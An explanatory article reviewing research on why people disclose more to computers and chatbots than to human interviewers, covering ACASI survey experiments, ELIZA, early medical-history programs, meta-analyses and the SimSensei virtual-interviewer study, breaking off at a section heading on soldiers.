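# Why people tell machines what they hide from people, and what AI systems should do about it

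## What does it mean to tell a machine more than a person?

People sometimes tell a computer things about themselves that they keep from doctors, interviewers, friends and family. Doctors and survey researchers have studied this since the 1960s, mostly because they wanted fuller answers to their questions. Chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language, have since made these disclosures part of private life.

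A person with bipolar disorder wrote, in response to Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey of Americans who use AI for social or emotional purposes, that they had told a chatbot they were thinking about suicide. They had not told their family, because they did not want to worry them, or their therapist, because they feared the therapist would force them into hospital.

The case alone does not show that only a machine could have drawn out this confession. A therapist can start a hospital admission, and the user presumably believes that a chatbot cannot. The user might have told the same thing to a person who lacked that power and was awake at the same hour.

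Self-disclosure means choosing to tell another party something personal about oneself. Psychologists have mostly studied it between two people, as something that builds their relationship. *Personally speaking*, a 2026 paper on disclosure to conversational assistants, describes it as normally reciprocal, meaning that when one person confides, the other answers with something about as intimate. Disclosure also varies in breadth and depth, a distinction that *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* takes from the psychology of relationships, so "telling more" can mean telling more things or telling more intimate things. Someone who tells a chatbot about many small embarrassments but never mentions the one thing that frightens them has disclosed broadly but not deeply.

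A disclosure asymmetry is a difference between what a person reveals to a machine and what the same or a similar person reveals to a human. People may reveal more to the machine or more to the human. A privileged disclosure is something a user has told an AI system and few or no people. "Privileged" here refers only to who knows, not to legal protection such as attorney-client privilege. A disclosure can stop being privileged, for example if the person in the case above tells a sister the next morning.

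### Three comparisons

The claim that people tell machines more can mean at least three things, and each needs its own kind of study.

In the oldest kind of study, some people answer a researcher's questions alone at a computer while others answer the same questions from an interviewer. One common version is audio computer-assisted self-interviewing (ACASI), in which respondents hear recorded questions on headphones and enter their answers. The computer works much like a paper form. It doesn't comment on the answers, and respondents know that researchers will use them. The main difference from an interview is that respondents don't have to say their answers to a person.

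In a belief manipulation, researchers tell some participants that their partner is a human and others that it is a machine, whatever the partner really is. In PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, Guy Laban of Ben-Gurion University of the Negev explains why his team used this method. His earlier work had found that people tend to disclose more to a human than to a robot or chatbot at a first meeting, but it was unclear whether the actual human mattered or only the label. The team therefore varied the label and kept everything else identical.

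Outside experiments, people also choose to open a chatbot instead of calling a friend. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 53 written accounts from people who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis. Respondents said they could not reach a professional or feared burdening the people around them. Without the chatbot, some of them would probably have told nobody.

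Evidence about one kind of disclosure to a machine does not easily apply to another. Suppose that survey respondents admit to more drug use at a computer than in front of an interviewer. This would be good evidence that a human questioner makes people hold back. But a chatbot replies, expresses sympathy and asks follow-up questions, which may bring back some of the social pressure that the computer survey removed. Survey respondents also only have to answer a question, while someone who turns to a chatbot when lying awake has to raise the subject unprompted.

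An experiment that varies whether participants believe they are talking to a person or a machine could find no difference in what they disclose, even if there is a large difference in ordinary life. The "human" in such an experiment is typically a stranger communicating by text, who will never meet the participant's mother, as a friend might. People who confide in someone they know risk gossip, worry and a changed friendship, and neither condition of the experiment includes those risks.

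Everyday use of AI is poor evidence of what causes people to tell it more than they tell other people. In the tables published with the Elon survey (Rainie and Husser, 2026), 47% of the least sociable users said they tell AI things they would not tell other people, compared with 32% of the most sociable. Talking to a machine may lead lonely people to reveal secrets. Or people with few confidants may simply have more that they have told no one, and would give the same answer about a diary. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it covers only people who had already chosen to use AI.

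### Amount, accuracy and willingness

Even within one comparison, people who disclose more may not be disclosing more accurately. Researchers often treat a higher count of embarrassing admissions as more accurate because they assume people hide such things more often than they invent them. That assumption is usually sensible for heavy drinking, but it is weaker for anything people might boast about. A person alone at a keyboard can also joke, exaggerate or hit the wrong key. To know whether the higher count is more accurate, researchers need a check from outside the conversation, such as a laboratory test or a medical record.

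Willingness to disclose also differs from disclosing. A person may say they would find it easier to tell a machine about an affair, and then not tell it. Studies also differ in whose judgement they rely on. *Digital Confessions*, an experiment with 286 people, compared conversations with a chatbot and with a human and found no difference in participants' ratings of how intimate their own disclosures were. Someone reading the transcripts might have judged the conversations differently.

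### The first machines

All of these ambiguities were present at the start. In 1965 Warner Slack, Lawrence Van Cura and others at the University of Wisconsin programmed a small laboratory computer called the LINC to take medical histories. Questions about allergies appeared on a screen, the patient pressed one of four keys, and the next question depended on the answer. In *Cyber medicine*, Slack (1998) recalls the first patient, an older man recovering from a heart attack, who sat in a darkened room, laughed at the program's remarks, and praised and criticised it aloud. Slack was sure that the man would never have spoken that way to a doctor in a white coat. But Slack was standing there watching, so the patient's openness was not due to being alone.

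The team then compared the computer's histories with doctors' records for 50 patients. *A Computer-Based Medical-History System* (Slack, Hicks and colleagues, 1966) found the computer superior on past allergies but less detailed on current asthma. In *Patient-Computer Dialogue*, a 2000 review, Slack summarized the study without the asthma result, saying that patients had communicated more relevant medical information to the computer than to their doctors. The published comparison is also limited because it used the histories physicians had recorded. If a patient mentioned hives and the doctor didn't write it down, the comparison would count that as information given only to the computer.

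Slack came to believe that the effect was real for embarrassing subjects. Early patients often said they found these easier to communicate to the computer than to their doctor, according to Slack's slides, which the health-computing association HIMSS has posted online. Slack called this "abreaction with the computer", after the psychoanalytic term for bringing buried feelings into the open, and acknowledged that some other researchers had found exceptions. When Slack's group asked patients to compare the computer with doctors they had known, the answers were mixed. Some patients said they preferred the computer and also said they preferred the doctor, apparently to avoid hurting anyone's feelings. This is an example of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good to whoever is asking.

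The same review gives a clear example of people who were willing to disclose more than they did. Over nine years, more than 3,200 hospital employees completed a computer interview about their health. About half said they had sometimes wanted to tell the computer more than it asked.

In the early 1970s Slack and his brother Charles went further and built a program that encouraged people to talk aloud about their emotional problems while it controlled a tape recorder. The program could detect speech but not understand it. One of their hypotheses was that the relationship with a doctor, though often helpful, can inhibit frankness. A later controlled study found that talking aloud to the computer lowered anxiety more than thinking quietly did, but the result doesn't show how talking to a therapist would have compared.

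The most famous early case is ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he wanted a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, and had no plan to give anyone a confidant. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, explains that the program scans a typed sentence for a keyword, matches the sentence against patterns linked to that word, and rearranges the pieces into a reply. If someone types that their boyfriend made them come here, the program can repeat the statement with the pronouns switched. If it finds no keyword, it uses a stock remark or something the user typed earlier. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates the kind of psychotherapist who mostly reflects patients' words back to them. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist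 can plausibly seem to know almost nothing about the world. A psychiatrist can respond to a story about a boat trip with "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant.

Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time and knew it was a program. She asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she asked him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Weizenbaum took this as evidence of how well the program kept up an illusion of understanding. It is at least as natural to think she wanted privacy from her employer, as anyone typing something personal might, whether into ELIZA or into a letter.

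Nobody has published what Weizenbaum's secretary typed to ELIZA. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, compare the versions of the story that Weizenbaum printed in 1967 and 1976, and note that later writers often confuse the secretary with the "young lady" in ELIZA's best-known sample dialogue. The story has also been exaggerated over time. In the 1967 version she politely asks for privacy, but in IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* she insists on it. The anecdote is decent evidence that one person wanted privacy with what she knew was a machine, but it cannot show that she told it more than she would have told a friend.

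Researchers soon began using computer interviews to assess suicide risk. In 1973 John Greist, a psychiatrist at the University of Wisconsin, and several colleagues reported giving a computer interview to 22 suicidal patients. The program summarised each patient's condition and predicted whether the patient would attempt suicide. The patients preferred the computer interview to talking to a physician. In a separate study of past cases, the computer predicted attempts more accurately than clinicians did. In a comparison published in 1974, the computer was more accurate than clinicians for people who attempted suicide but slightly less accurate for people who did not. A program that merely rated more people as at risk would produce the same pattern.

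When a computer predicts suicide risk better than a clinician, that does not necessarily mean patients told it more. *Assessment of Suicide Risk by Computer-Delivered Self-Rating Questionnaire*, a later study in the same line of work by Levine, Ancil and Roberts, examined 102 patients admitted to hospital after deliberate self-harm. Each patient answered questions on a computer and then saw a psychiatrist, and the computer predicted suicidality better. But the study also found that a patient's personality affected how the clinician perceived the illness, so the clinicians may have heard everything the computer recorded and weighed it badly.

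### How many people confide in AI

The best general figures come from the United States, where the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of them use chatbots and one in ten use them for emotional support. Among adults under 30, one in five use them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

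The Elon University survey, which the polling firm YouGov carried out in May 2026, classed 27% of adult internet users as people who use AI for companionship, a broad category that includes anyone who uses a chatbot for amusement. About two thirds of this group had used AI to entertain themselves, and 32% had used it to discuss their feelings. That 32% is roughly 9% of all adult internet users, which is close to Pew's one in ten.

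Rainie and Husser asked 1,000 of these users: "Do you ever tell AI things that you would NOT tell other people?" Thirty-nine percent said yes, which is equivalent to around one in ten of all adult internet users. The share was 53% among the heaviest users and 14% among the lightest. But when asked whom they would rather talk to, 59% of the group chose friends or family and 11% chose AI.

A yes to that question can refer to many different things. In the written answers that Elon University published, respondents mention miscarriages, spousal abuse and sexual orientation, but also fertiliser weights for growing peppers and recipes for dishes they pretend to be good at making. People keep some things to themselves because they are shameful, and others because nobody would want to listen. Several respondents declined to answer, and one asked why they would tell a survey what they do not tell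 other people, so the deepest secrets are probably missing from any such list.

DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), published in August, reports on a survey of nearly 2,000 American adults. Of those who use AI, 32% said they had confided something to a chatbot that they had kept from a parent, a colleague, a close friend or a health professional. If half of adults use chatbots, as Pew found, that would be about 16% of all adults, somewhat above Elon's figure. The wording may explain part of the gap, since someone who had told their spouse but not a colleague could truthfully say yes. DuckDuckGo also sells privacy products and argues in the article that most AI companies do not keep users' secrets, so it has an interest in a high figure. Only a quarter of respondents realised that the police can subpoena AI chats.

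These figures are all American and may not hold elsewhere. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven countries and found that people in the United States and Britain were more positive about using AI for emotional support than people in mainland Europe. The Dutch and Italians were the most sceptical.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates from the company's own traffic that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations containing explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts this to 1.2 million people a week, out of more than 800 million users.

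OpenAI warns that the estimate could change significantly, because small differences in method have large effects when the event is so rare. For example, a detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would produce 800,000 false positives a week. The estimate also includes people who had already told a partner or a doctor.

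## Do people report more to a computer than to an interviewer?

People usually report more to a computer if the subject is embarrassing and nobody else can see the screen. Most of the evidence comes from survey researchers who wanted to fix figures they knew were wrong. *Asking Sensitive Questions* (Tourangeau and Smith, 1996) gives two examples. A large national survey of American women seemed to have captured fewer than half of the abortions that clinics had counted. Men also consistently report more female partners than women report male partners, although the two totals have to match in a closed population.

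The AIDS epidemic made such errors more serious, because public health officials needed to know how many people injected drugs or had risky sex. If people were hiding these things from interviewers, an obvious remedy was to let them answer without one.

### How ACASI works

Tourangeau and Smith's own study shows how audio computer-assisted self-interviewing works. An interviewer visits someone at home with a laptop, types in an identification number and explains how to answer. The first few questions are for practice. The respondent wears headphones, and each question appears by itself on the screen while a recorded voice reads it out. The respondent types a number, and the next question appears. Brief instructions along the top of the screen explain how to go back or refuse a question. Meanwhile the interviewer does paperwork, and is told not to look at the screen and to listen only for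 beeps that might mean the respondent is stuck.

In an ordinary interview, the interviewer hears every answer, and so might a husband in the next room. With a paper questionnaire, nobody hears the answers, but somebody could read the completed form, and the respondent must read well enough to fill it in. With audio computer-assisted self-interviewing (ACASI), nobody hears the answers, there is no completed form to find, and people who read badly can still take part, although the interviewer is still in the room.

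ACASI changes more than privacy. Tourangeau and Smith suggest that a laptop, which was still a novelty in many homes in 1994, could make a survey seem more important or more scientific. Hearing a question may also make it easier to understand. So if ACASI produces more admissions, privacy is a likely reason but may not be the only one.

### The computer against a live interviewer

Tourangeau and Smith randomly assigned households in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, to one of three methods. In one group, an interviewer read the questions from a laptop and typed in the answers. In the second, respondents read the same questions on the laptop and entered their own answers. The third group used audio computer-assisted self-interviewing (ACASI), which was the same except that respondents also heard the questions through headphones. The analysis covers 339 people, nearly all between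 18 and 45.

| Share who reported | Interviewer | Computer without sound | ACASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever using marijuana | 44.8% | 58.0% | 66.3% |
| Ever using cocaine | 11.3% | 11.4% | 20.4% |
| Oral sex in the past five years | 51.5% | 64.6% | 75.3% |
| Anal sex in the past five years | 4.8% | 9.8% | 20.2% |

These differences are large, but the groups were small. About 5 people in the interviewer group reported anal sex, compared with about 20 in the ACASI group. Of the study's six drug measures, which covered marijuana and cocaine use over three periods, only lifetime marijuana use differed significantly between the methods.

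The comparison also had some problems. The ACASI group happened to be better educated, although adjusting for education did not change the conclusions. ACASI also needed faster laptops, which the team gave to eight interviewers who conducted only ACASI sessions in the main round. Some of the difference could therefore come from the interviewers rather than from ACASI itself.

Still, the result fits earlier studies that Tourangeau and Smith review. In a 1984 survey by Waterton and Duffy, people reported about 35% more drinking to a computer than to an interviewer. Lucas and colleagues had found a 30% gap in 1977 among men in treatment for alcohol problems. In a 1992 study by Locke and colleagues, potential blood donors admitted to more HIV risk factors on a computer than in a conventional interview, and rated the computer as more private.

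All of these comparisons change two things at once. The people at the computer were using a machine, and they also had no interviewer. A paper questionnaire would have removed the interviewer without adding a machine.

### The computer against a paper form

The most famous ACASI study compared a computer with a paper questionnaire, although people often describe it as if it had compared a computer with a person. In 1998 Turner, Ku and colleagues reported in *Science* on 1,690 respondents to the 1995 National Survey of Adolescent Males, an American survey of teenage boys and young men. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent either to ACASI or to a paper questionnaire that he filled in himself. Neither group had to tell an interviewer their answers to the questions being compared.

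Respondents reported more risky behavior on a computer than on paper when asked identical questions, according to Education Week's *Survey Method Unveils More Risky Behavior* (1998). On the computer, 5.5% reported sex with another male, compared with 1.5% on paper. The rates were 6% and 3.3% for crack cocaine, and 12% and 8% for carrying a gun. Turner and colleagues also found that reports of injecting drugs, and of sex with people who inject, were at least three times as high on the computer.

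The size of the gap surprised the researchers. Turner told the HIV magazine POZ that "nobody thought the discrepancy was this large". The survey compared a computer with a paper form, so it didn't test the conclusion of the POZ article, *Say What*, that American boys are more at ease confessing to a computer than to a person. If anything, the survey suggests that teenage boys don't consider a paper form very private when they have to hand it back.

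Some boys may also have been unable to read the form properly, which Education Week mentions as a weakness of paper surveys. Someone who struggles with a question may tick "no" to get past it. ACASI removed both the visible form and the need to read, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each mattered.

Another possible explanation is that some boys were joking. The gaps for male-male sex, crack and guns are 4, 2.7 and 4 percentage points. If three or four boys in every hundred had answered yes to everything on the laptop as a joke, the results would look much like this. A rate as low as 1.5% is easy to distort, because it represents only about 13 boys even in half the sample. The rates alone don't show whether boys were joking, but they could also have given joke answers on paper, and it isn't obvious why many more would do so on a laptop.

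### Is it the computer or the privacy?

Jobe and colleagues tested the effects of the computer and of privacy separately in a study of 1,000 women in Chicago, which Tourangeau and Smith describe. Two groups answered an interviewer, who used a computer with one group and paper with the other. Two more groups answered alone, one on a computer and one on paper. Using a computer made little difference to what the women reported, but answering alone made a clear difference, especially for sexual behaviour.

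Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, also find that people disclose more to a computer. *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) combined 39 experiments from 1969 to 1994, with 100 measures in total. It expressed each result as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the two groups' average disclosure divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. People disclosed more on a computer, with an overall *d* of 0.33. The effect was 0.62 when the computer was compared with a face-to-face interview and 0.20 when it was compared with a paper form.

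If disclosure follows a bell curve, a *d* of 0.62 means that the average person at a computer discloses more than about 73% of people in interviews. A *d* of 0.20 means that the average person at a computer discloses more than about 58% of people filling out paper forms, where 50% would mean no difference.

We would expect this if most of the effect comes from the absence of a listener. Answering on a computer instead of in an interview spares people from admitting heroin use to a stranger's face. People who would otherwise answer on paper are already spared that, so the only changes for them are the loss of the paper form and perhaps how they feel about computers. Weisband and Kiesler also found a larger effect for sensitive questions (0.35) than for others (0.16), which fits the same explanation. They mention an unpublished experiment in which a small picture of the interviewer on the screen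 did not inhibit people the way the interviewer's real presence did. Lind and colleagues later studied this question with animated interviewers.

The overall figure of 0.33 deserves some caution. Results varied across the studies much more than chance would explain, and when Weisband and Kiesler removed six outliers, the figure fell to 0.21. They also defined disclosure broadly, counting even consumers' complaints about products.

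Two later meta-analyses compared computer questionnaires with paper ones. Richman and colleagues (1999) also included interviews, and concentrated on personality scales and on questionnaires that measure how far people try to look good. Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, summarise that work as finding a small and generally insignificant advantage for computers over paper. They argue that this is little evidence of how people report behaviour, because someone may describe their character the same way on paper and on screen but hide their cocaine use on one of them.

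Gnambs and Kaspar collected 460 comparisons of how many people admitted to specific things, such as taking drugs, shoplifting or attempting suicide, on a computer and on paper. These came from 48 samples with a total of 125,672 people. On average, the share who said yes was 1.19 times as high on a computer as on paper. The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behaviour and 1.17 for drink, drugs and tobacco. The differences were not statistically significant for delinquency (1.14) or for having been abused or suicidal (1.07). This last category, which had the smallest difference, is the closest to what worries people about chatbots.

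For comparison, Gnambs and Kaspar cite a 2007 review by Tourangeau and Yan of seven studies in which people reported illegal drug use either privately or to an interviewer. Reported use was 1.3 times as high, at the median, when people answered privately. In ten samples from the same review, reporting was only 1.08 times as high on a computer as on paper.

### How big is an odds ratio of 1.5?

Survey researchers often report these effects as odds ratios, which make them sound larger than they are. The odds of an answer are the share of people who give it divided by the share who don't. If 5% of people admit to something in an interview, the odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. An odds ratio of 1.5 for the computer compared with the interview raises the odds to about 0.079, or 7.3% of people. In a survey of 1,000 people, about 73 would admit to it on a computer, compared with 50 in an interview.

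Another 23 people in every thousand is a lot for a public health agency that has to estimate how many people inject drugs. It shows much less about human nature, because 927 people still answered "no" as before, whether or not it was true.

Gnambs and Kaspar call their measure an odds ratio, but they calculate it by dividing one percentage by the other. The difference hardly matters for rare behaviour but is large for common behaviour. A rise from 5% to 7.5% gives about 1.5 by either calculation. In Tourangeau and Smith's study, reported lifetime marijuana use rose from 44.8% with an interviewer to 66.3% with ACASI. Dividing those percentages also gives about 1.5, but the odds ratio is 2.4.

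Gnambs and Kaspar's average of 1.19 would raise a reporting rate of 5% to about 6%. Their higher figure of 1.51 would raise it to about 7.6%. The higher figure is a statistical model's prediction for a moderately sensitive question asked in 2008. The model uses only American samples and adjusts for the year, the sensitivity of the topic and the conditions in which people answered. The lower figure is closer to what the studies found on average.

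### When a higher number is not a truer one

The usual assumption that more admissions mean more honesty is well founded for most of these subjects. Gnambs and Kaspar cite a review in which survey estimates of the share of people who smoke were up to nine percentage points lower than estimates from chemical tests. If people under-report smoking, they presumably under-report heroin use too.

The assumption fails for things people are proud of. In Tourangeau and Smith's study, men reported an average of 8.4 female partners over their lifetimes and women reported 4.8 male partners. Some of this gap may have a cause other than misreporting, such as surveys missing a few women with very many partners. But Tourangeau and Smith thought the most plausible explanation was that men overstate their number and women leave some partners out. They predicted that men would report fewer partners and women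 more if they could answer privately.

Women reported about 1.6 times as many partners in the past year with ACASI as with an interviewer, while men reported about a quarter fewer. Men who used the computer without sound reported between 10% and 46% fewer partners than men with an interviewer, depending on the period. Both women and men seem to have been trying less hard to impress when they used a computer. If higher numbers were always truer, the computer would have made women more honest and men less honest, which makes less sense.

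This opposite movement was not statistically significant on its own. It was clearest among people who had just responded to disapproving statements about sex, such as that casual relations are unwise. In that group, the gap between men and women disappeared when they answered by computer. Among people who had read permissive statements instead, the method made relatively little difference.

Another part of the same experiment gives reason for caution about treating these numbers as secrets that the computer uncovered. Some respondents chose their number of partners from a list that ran from 0 to "5 or more", and others from one that ran up to "100 or more". The average for the past year was 1.4 with the first list and 3.4 with the second, while the three interviewing methods produced averages between 1.9 and 2.3. The list affected the answers far more than the interviewing method did, so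 many people evidently don't have an exact figure in mind to reveal or conceal.

### Checking answers against records

Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, tested whether people answer more truthfully in private. They asked recent university graduates about their academic records, which the university had on file. Each graduate was randomly assigned to a human interviewer by telephone, a recorded voice by telephone (a forerunner of today's AI telephone interviewers) or a website.

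The graduates reported more sensitive information, and answered more accurately, on the website than with the human interviewer. Results for the recorded voice fell between the two. According to Gnambs and Kaspar's account of the study, the improvement was in questions about things like bad grades and a low grade average, which graduates concealed significantly less often on the website than on the telephone.

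This is the best evidence that the extra admissions are mostly real, because the researchers checked answers against the graduates' files. If a graduate had claimed to have failed a course as a joke, the check would have shown the answer was false. The study also found that what people regard as sensitive depends on their own record. A question about failed courses is presumably harmless to someone who never failed one, so only a minority of respondents have anything to hide on a given question. An average over all respondents will therefore understate how much the method matters for that minority.

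But grades are only mildly sensitive. The graduates might also have guessed that their university could look up the answers, which would have discouraged lying in all three groups. And the interviewers spoke to them by telephone, not in person. The study supports the view that people are more truthful without an interviewer, but it doesn't show that they are more truthful on a website than on paper.

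Gnambs and Kaspar also review checks on reports of sex and drug use. In a study by Hewett and colleagues (2008), people's answers about risky sex predicted whether they had a sexually transmitted infection better when they used ACASI than when they talked to an interviewer. Van Griensven and colleagues (2006) compared reports of drug use in Thailand with biological tests and found computer answers more accurate than paper ones, although this rests on a descriptive comparison. Both results count against the idea that people at computers are mostly fooling around, because then their answers would match the tests less well.

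However, Gnambs and Kaspar cite work by Lelkes and colleagues (2012) in which people who answered anonymously reported more undesirable behaviour but reported it less accurately. The suggested reason is that people take less care over answers they can't be held accountable for. Answering anonymously is different from answering on a computer, but a survey that offers both could get more honest answers from some respondents and more careless ones from others.

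Even honest answers can give a wrong total if some people are less likely to respond than others. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 graduates failed a course, and half of those 100 ignore the survey while everyone else replies truthfully. The survey will find 50 failures among 950 people, or about 5%, when the true rate is 10%. A web survey could therefore draw more candid answers but still miss cases because fewer people with something to hide reply. Sakshaug, Yan and Tourangeau (2010), in *Nonresponse error, measurement error, and mode of data collection*, looked for this trade-off in an alumni survey that used the same three methods. In Tourangeau and Smith's Cook County study, about 57% of eligible people took part, and that rate did not differ significantly by method. Kreuter (2019), in slides on sensitive questions, advises researchers not to choose a method by increased rates alone.

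### When the computer makes no difference, or makes people hold back

People have sometimes reported less on a computer than on paper. Beebe, Harrison and colleagues (1998), in *An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting*, asked 368 pupils in Minnesota about drugs, sex, crime, self-harm and abuse at home. Pupils who answered on paper reported more on most of these topics than pupils who used computers. Among the computer users, those who sat very close to other pupils reported the least.

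The likely reason is that someone in the next chair can easily read an upright screen, while a pupil can cover a sheet of paper with an arm. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply feel freer with a machine, because these pupils had a machine but no private place to use it.

The same pattern appears when many studies are analyzed together. In Gnambs and Kaspar's analysis of American samples, the predicted advantage of the computer over paper was a ratio of 1.61 when people answered alone, but only 1.18 in a group. Whether a researcher supervised made no clear difference, perhaps because teenagers, who make up much of the data, worry more about their classmates than about a researcher they will never see again.

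The audio part of ACASI also added nothing on average. In Cook County, people who heard the questions through headphones had reported more lifetime partners and more anal sex than people who read the same questions in silence. But across Gnambs and Kaspar's studies, the advantage over paper was about the same with sound (1.36) as without it (1.40). The two researchers speculate that recorded questions help mainly people who read poorly, and that few such people took part in the studies.

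For questions about personality and mental health, the advantage may not exist. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires*, a later meta-analysis, tested the "candor hypothesis" that people present themselves less favourably in an online questionnaire because they feel more private. It compared computers with paper on scales of social desirability, personality and psychological symptoms, the last with a total of 16,034 participants. The overall effect was 0.01, practically zero, which suggests that people report about as many depressive symptoms on a computer as on paper.

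That contrasts sharply with the older studies, in which psychiatric and medical patients showed some of the largest effects. This is partly because many older studies compared the computer with an interviewer, but the effect also seems to have shrunk. In Weisband and Kiesler's analysis, the average *d* was 0.63 for studies published up to 1982, 0.28 for the next few years, 0.44 for 1987 to 1991, and significantly lower for 1992 to 1994. The decline remained when they looked only at sensitive questions or only at patients.

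Weisband and Kiesler suggest that people may have become less awed by computers, or learned that what they type is kept. If so, students, who knew computers better than most adults at the time, should have shown a smaller effect, but they did not. A more mundane possibility is that early programs often gave people no way to change an answer, so someone who regretted an admission could not erase it as they could on paper.

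Gnambs and Kaspar estimate that the computer's advantage over paper fell from 1.25 in 1995 to 1.08 in 2000, then rose to 1.19 by 2005, perhaps because online surveys let people answer in private at home. Their data end in 2010, before most people had smartphones.

Nearly all of the comparisons with paper involve anonymous respondents. Gnambs and Kaspar excluded studies that linked sensitive answers to identifiable people, because earlier research had suggested that people report more on a computer than on paper only when they are anonymous. The findings may therefore not apply to people who confide in a chatbot, since they have often signed in with an email address.

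## Does it matter whether people believe a human is listening?

People seem to be somewhat more guarded when they believe a human is listening. In the main experiment on this question, people felt less afraid of being judged by an on-screen interviewer when they thought only software controlled it. The effect was modest, and other studies complicate the picture. A humanlike face can make people hold back even when a computer is asking the questions, and people say more to a person than to a machine about everyday subjects.

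Computer questionnaires remove the interviewer's face and reactions along with the human listener, so they can't show whether believing a human is listening matters in itself. Researchers can separate these with a virtual human, an animated character that holds a conversation and is run by software or by a hidden operator. In a belief manipulation, they keep the character the same and change only whether they describe it as run by a person or by software.

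Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) tested this in a mock job interview by telling some participants that the interviewer was human and others that it was a machine. Both groups reported similar feelings and similar impressions of the interviewer. But participants who believed the interviewer was human made more of the social displays that people use to engage or appease someone. They seem to have tried harder to please the interviewer.

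### One character with two descriptions

The best-known experiment of this kind used SimSensei, a system that the University of Southern California built to look for signs of depression and other mental health problems. Its character, Ellie, appears on a screen and speaks aloud. She can also ask follow-up questions, nod and express sympathy. An interview begins with easy questions, such as where the person is from, then moves to symptoms such as poor sleep, and ends with something more cheerful, such as what the person is proudest of. Some questions were very personal, according to *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up* (Abrams, 2014), the university's own account of the research. For example, Ellie asked what participants felt guilty about and about an event they wished they could erase from memory.

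*It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 conference paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, describes a study of 239 adults recruited through the classified-advertising site Craigslist. Software ran the character for some participants. For others, an operator in another room decided when it should speak, nod, sympathise or ask a follow-up question, choosing from the same set of responses the software used.

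Separately, the researchers told each participant one of two stories, chosen at random. One group heard that the character used artificial intelligence to understand them and choose its replies. The other heard that it was like a puppet, and that a colleague in another room would see and hear them and choose what it said. Both groups heard that nobody else would be in the room and that their anonymity was safe.

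Some people therefore believed they were alone with a program while an operator was listening, and others believed an operator was listening when none was. The software was a clumsier interviewer than the operators, so if people had been told the truth, the researchers could not have separated the effect of believing in a human listener from the effect of having a better conversation. The operators were not supposed to know which story a participant had heard, and the team discarded 21 sessions in which the operator found out.

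Besides presenting the partner as a human instead of a machine, the puppet story told participants that a stranger was watching them live. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether an audience inhibits people than of whether they would rather confide in a machine. One participant who had heard the puppet story complained about the people listening in the other room and said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

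### What the belief changed

After the interview, participants filled in questionnaires. One measured how much they had feared being judged by the interviewer. Another measured impression management, which is how much people try to look good to others, by how strongly they agreed with flattering statements about themselves. In a third, they rated how easy the system was to use.

| Average score | Told "computer" | Told "human" | Software ran it | Operator ran it |
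|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of being judged | 16.5 | 18.6 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| Impression management | 56.3 | 59.8 | 58.4 | 57.7 |
| Usability | 72.5 | 68.5 | 67.2 | 73.9 |

People who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid and tried less hard to look good, although the second difference only just reached statistical significance. Whether a human or software actually ran the character made no significant difference to either. It affected only the usability ratings, which were higher with a human operator, presumably because the software made more mistakes.

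Gratch and colleagues report the effect on fear as a *d* of 0.75, which would be fairly large. But the averages and test result in the same paper give a *d* of about 0.39. That would mean the average person who believed they were talking to a computer was less afraid than about 65% of those who believed they were talking to a human operator. Both groups' averages were towards the unafraid end of the scale.

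The team's second paper on the experiment, also from 2014, added two measures taken from recordings of the interviews. People who believed they were talking to a computer showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose, according to Health Exec's *Patients share more with virtual docs*. These measures are valuable because they don't depend on people's own later accounts, but they don't count what anyone revealed. Two people could describe the same divorce, one tearfully and one with a fixed smile, and an observer might well rate the first as more open.

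The researchers also analysed only 154 of the 239 people, 77 for each story. They left out sessions that went wrong and everyone who gave the wrong answer when asked whether a computer or a human had controlled the character. At least 55 people must have been excluded for their answers. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to study belief, but it means that chance alone no longer decided who was in each group. If suspicious people were more likely to reject one story than the other, the groups would have differed in suspicion as well as in belief.

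Jorgenson, Ozkes and colleagues, in *Virtual Assistants are Unlikely to Reduce Patient Non-Disclosure* (2024), argue that the experiment is weak evidence about real patients. They point out that the observers' ratings differed by only about 0.54 on a scale from −3 to +3, and that the "human" condition was unusually unpleasant because participants had to confide in an unseen stranger who spoke through a cartoon. They report the result for fear backwards, but this objection doesn't depend on it and seems right. The experiment gives good evidence that a hidden observer makes people uneasy, but it didn't test whether they would be more open with Ellie than with a doctor in person.

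In one of their own surveys, Jorgenson and colleagues asked 144 students to imagine giving their medical history to a doctor's staff or to a virtual assistant. The students said they would be slightly more truthful with the staff. Sexual health was the only subject on which they favoured the assistant, and that difference was not statistically significant. What students imagine doing is weak evidence of what patients would do, but Jorgenson and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A virtual assistant in a clinic passes its notes to the doctor, so the doctor learns what the patient said either way.

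### Soldiers and the official form

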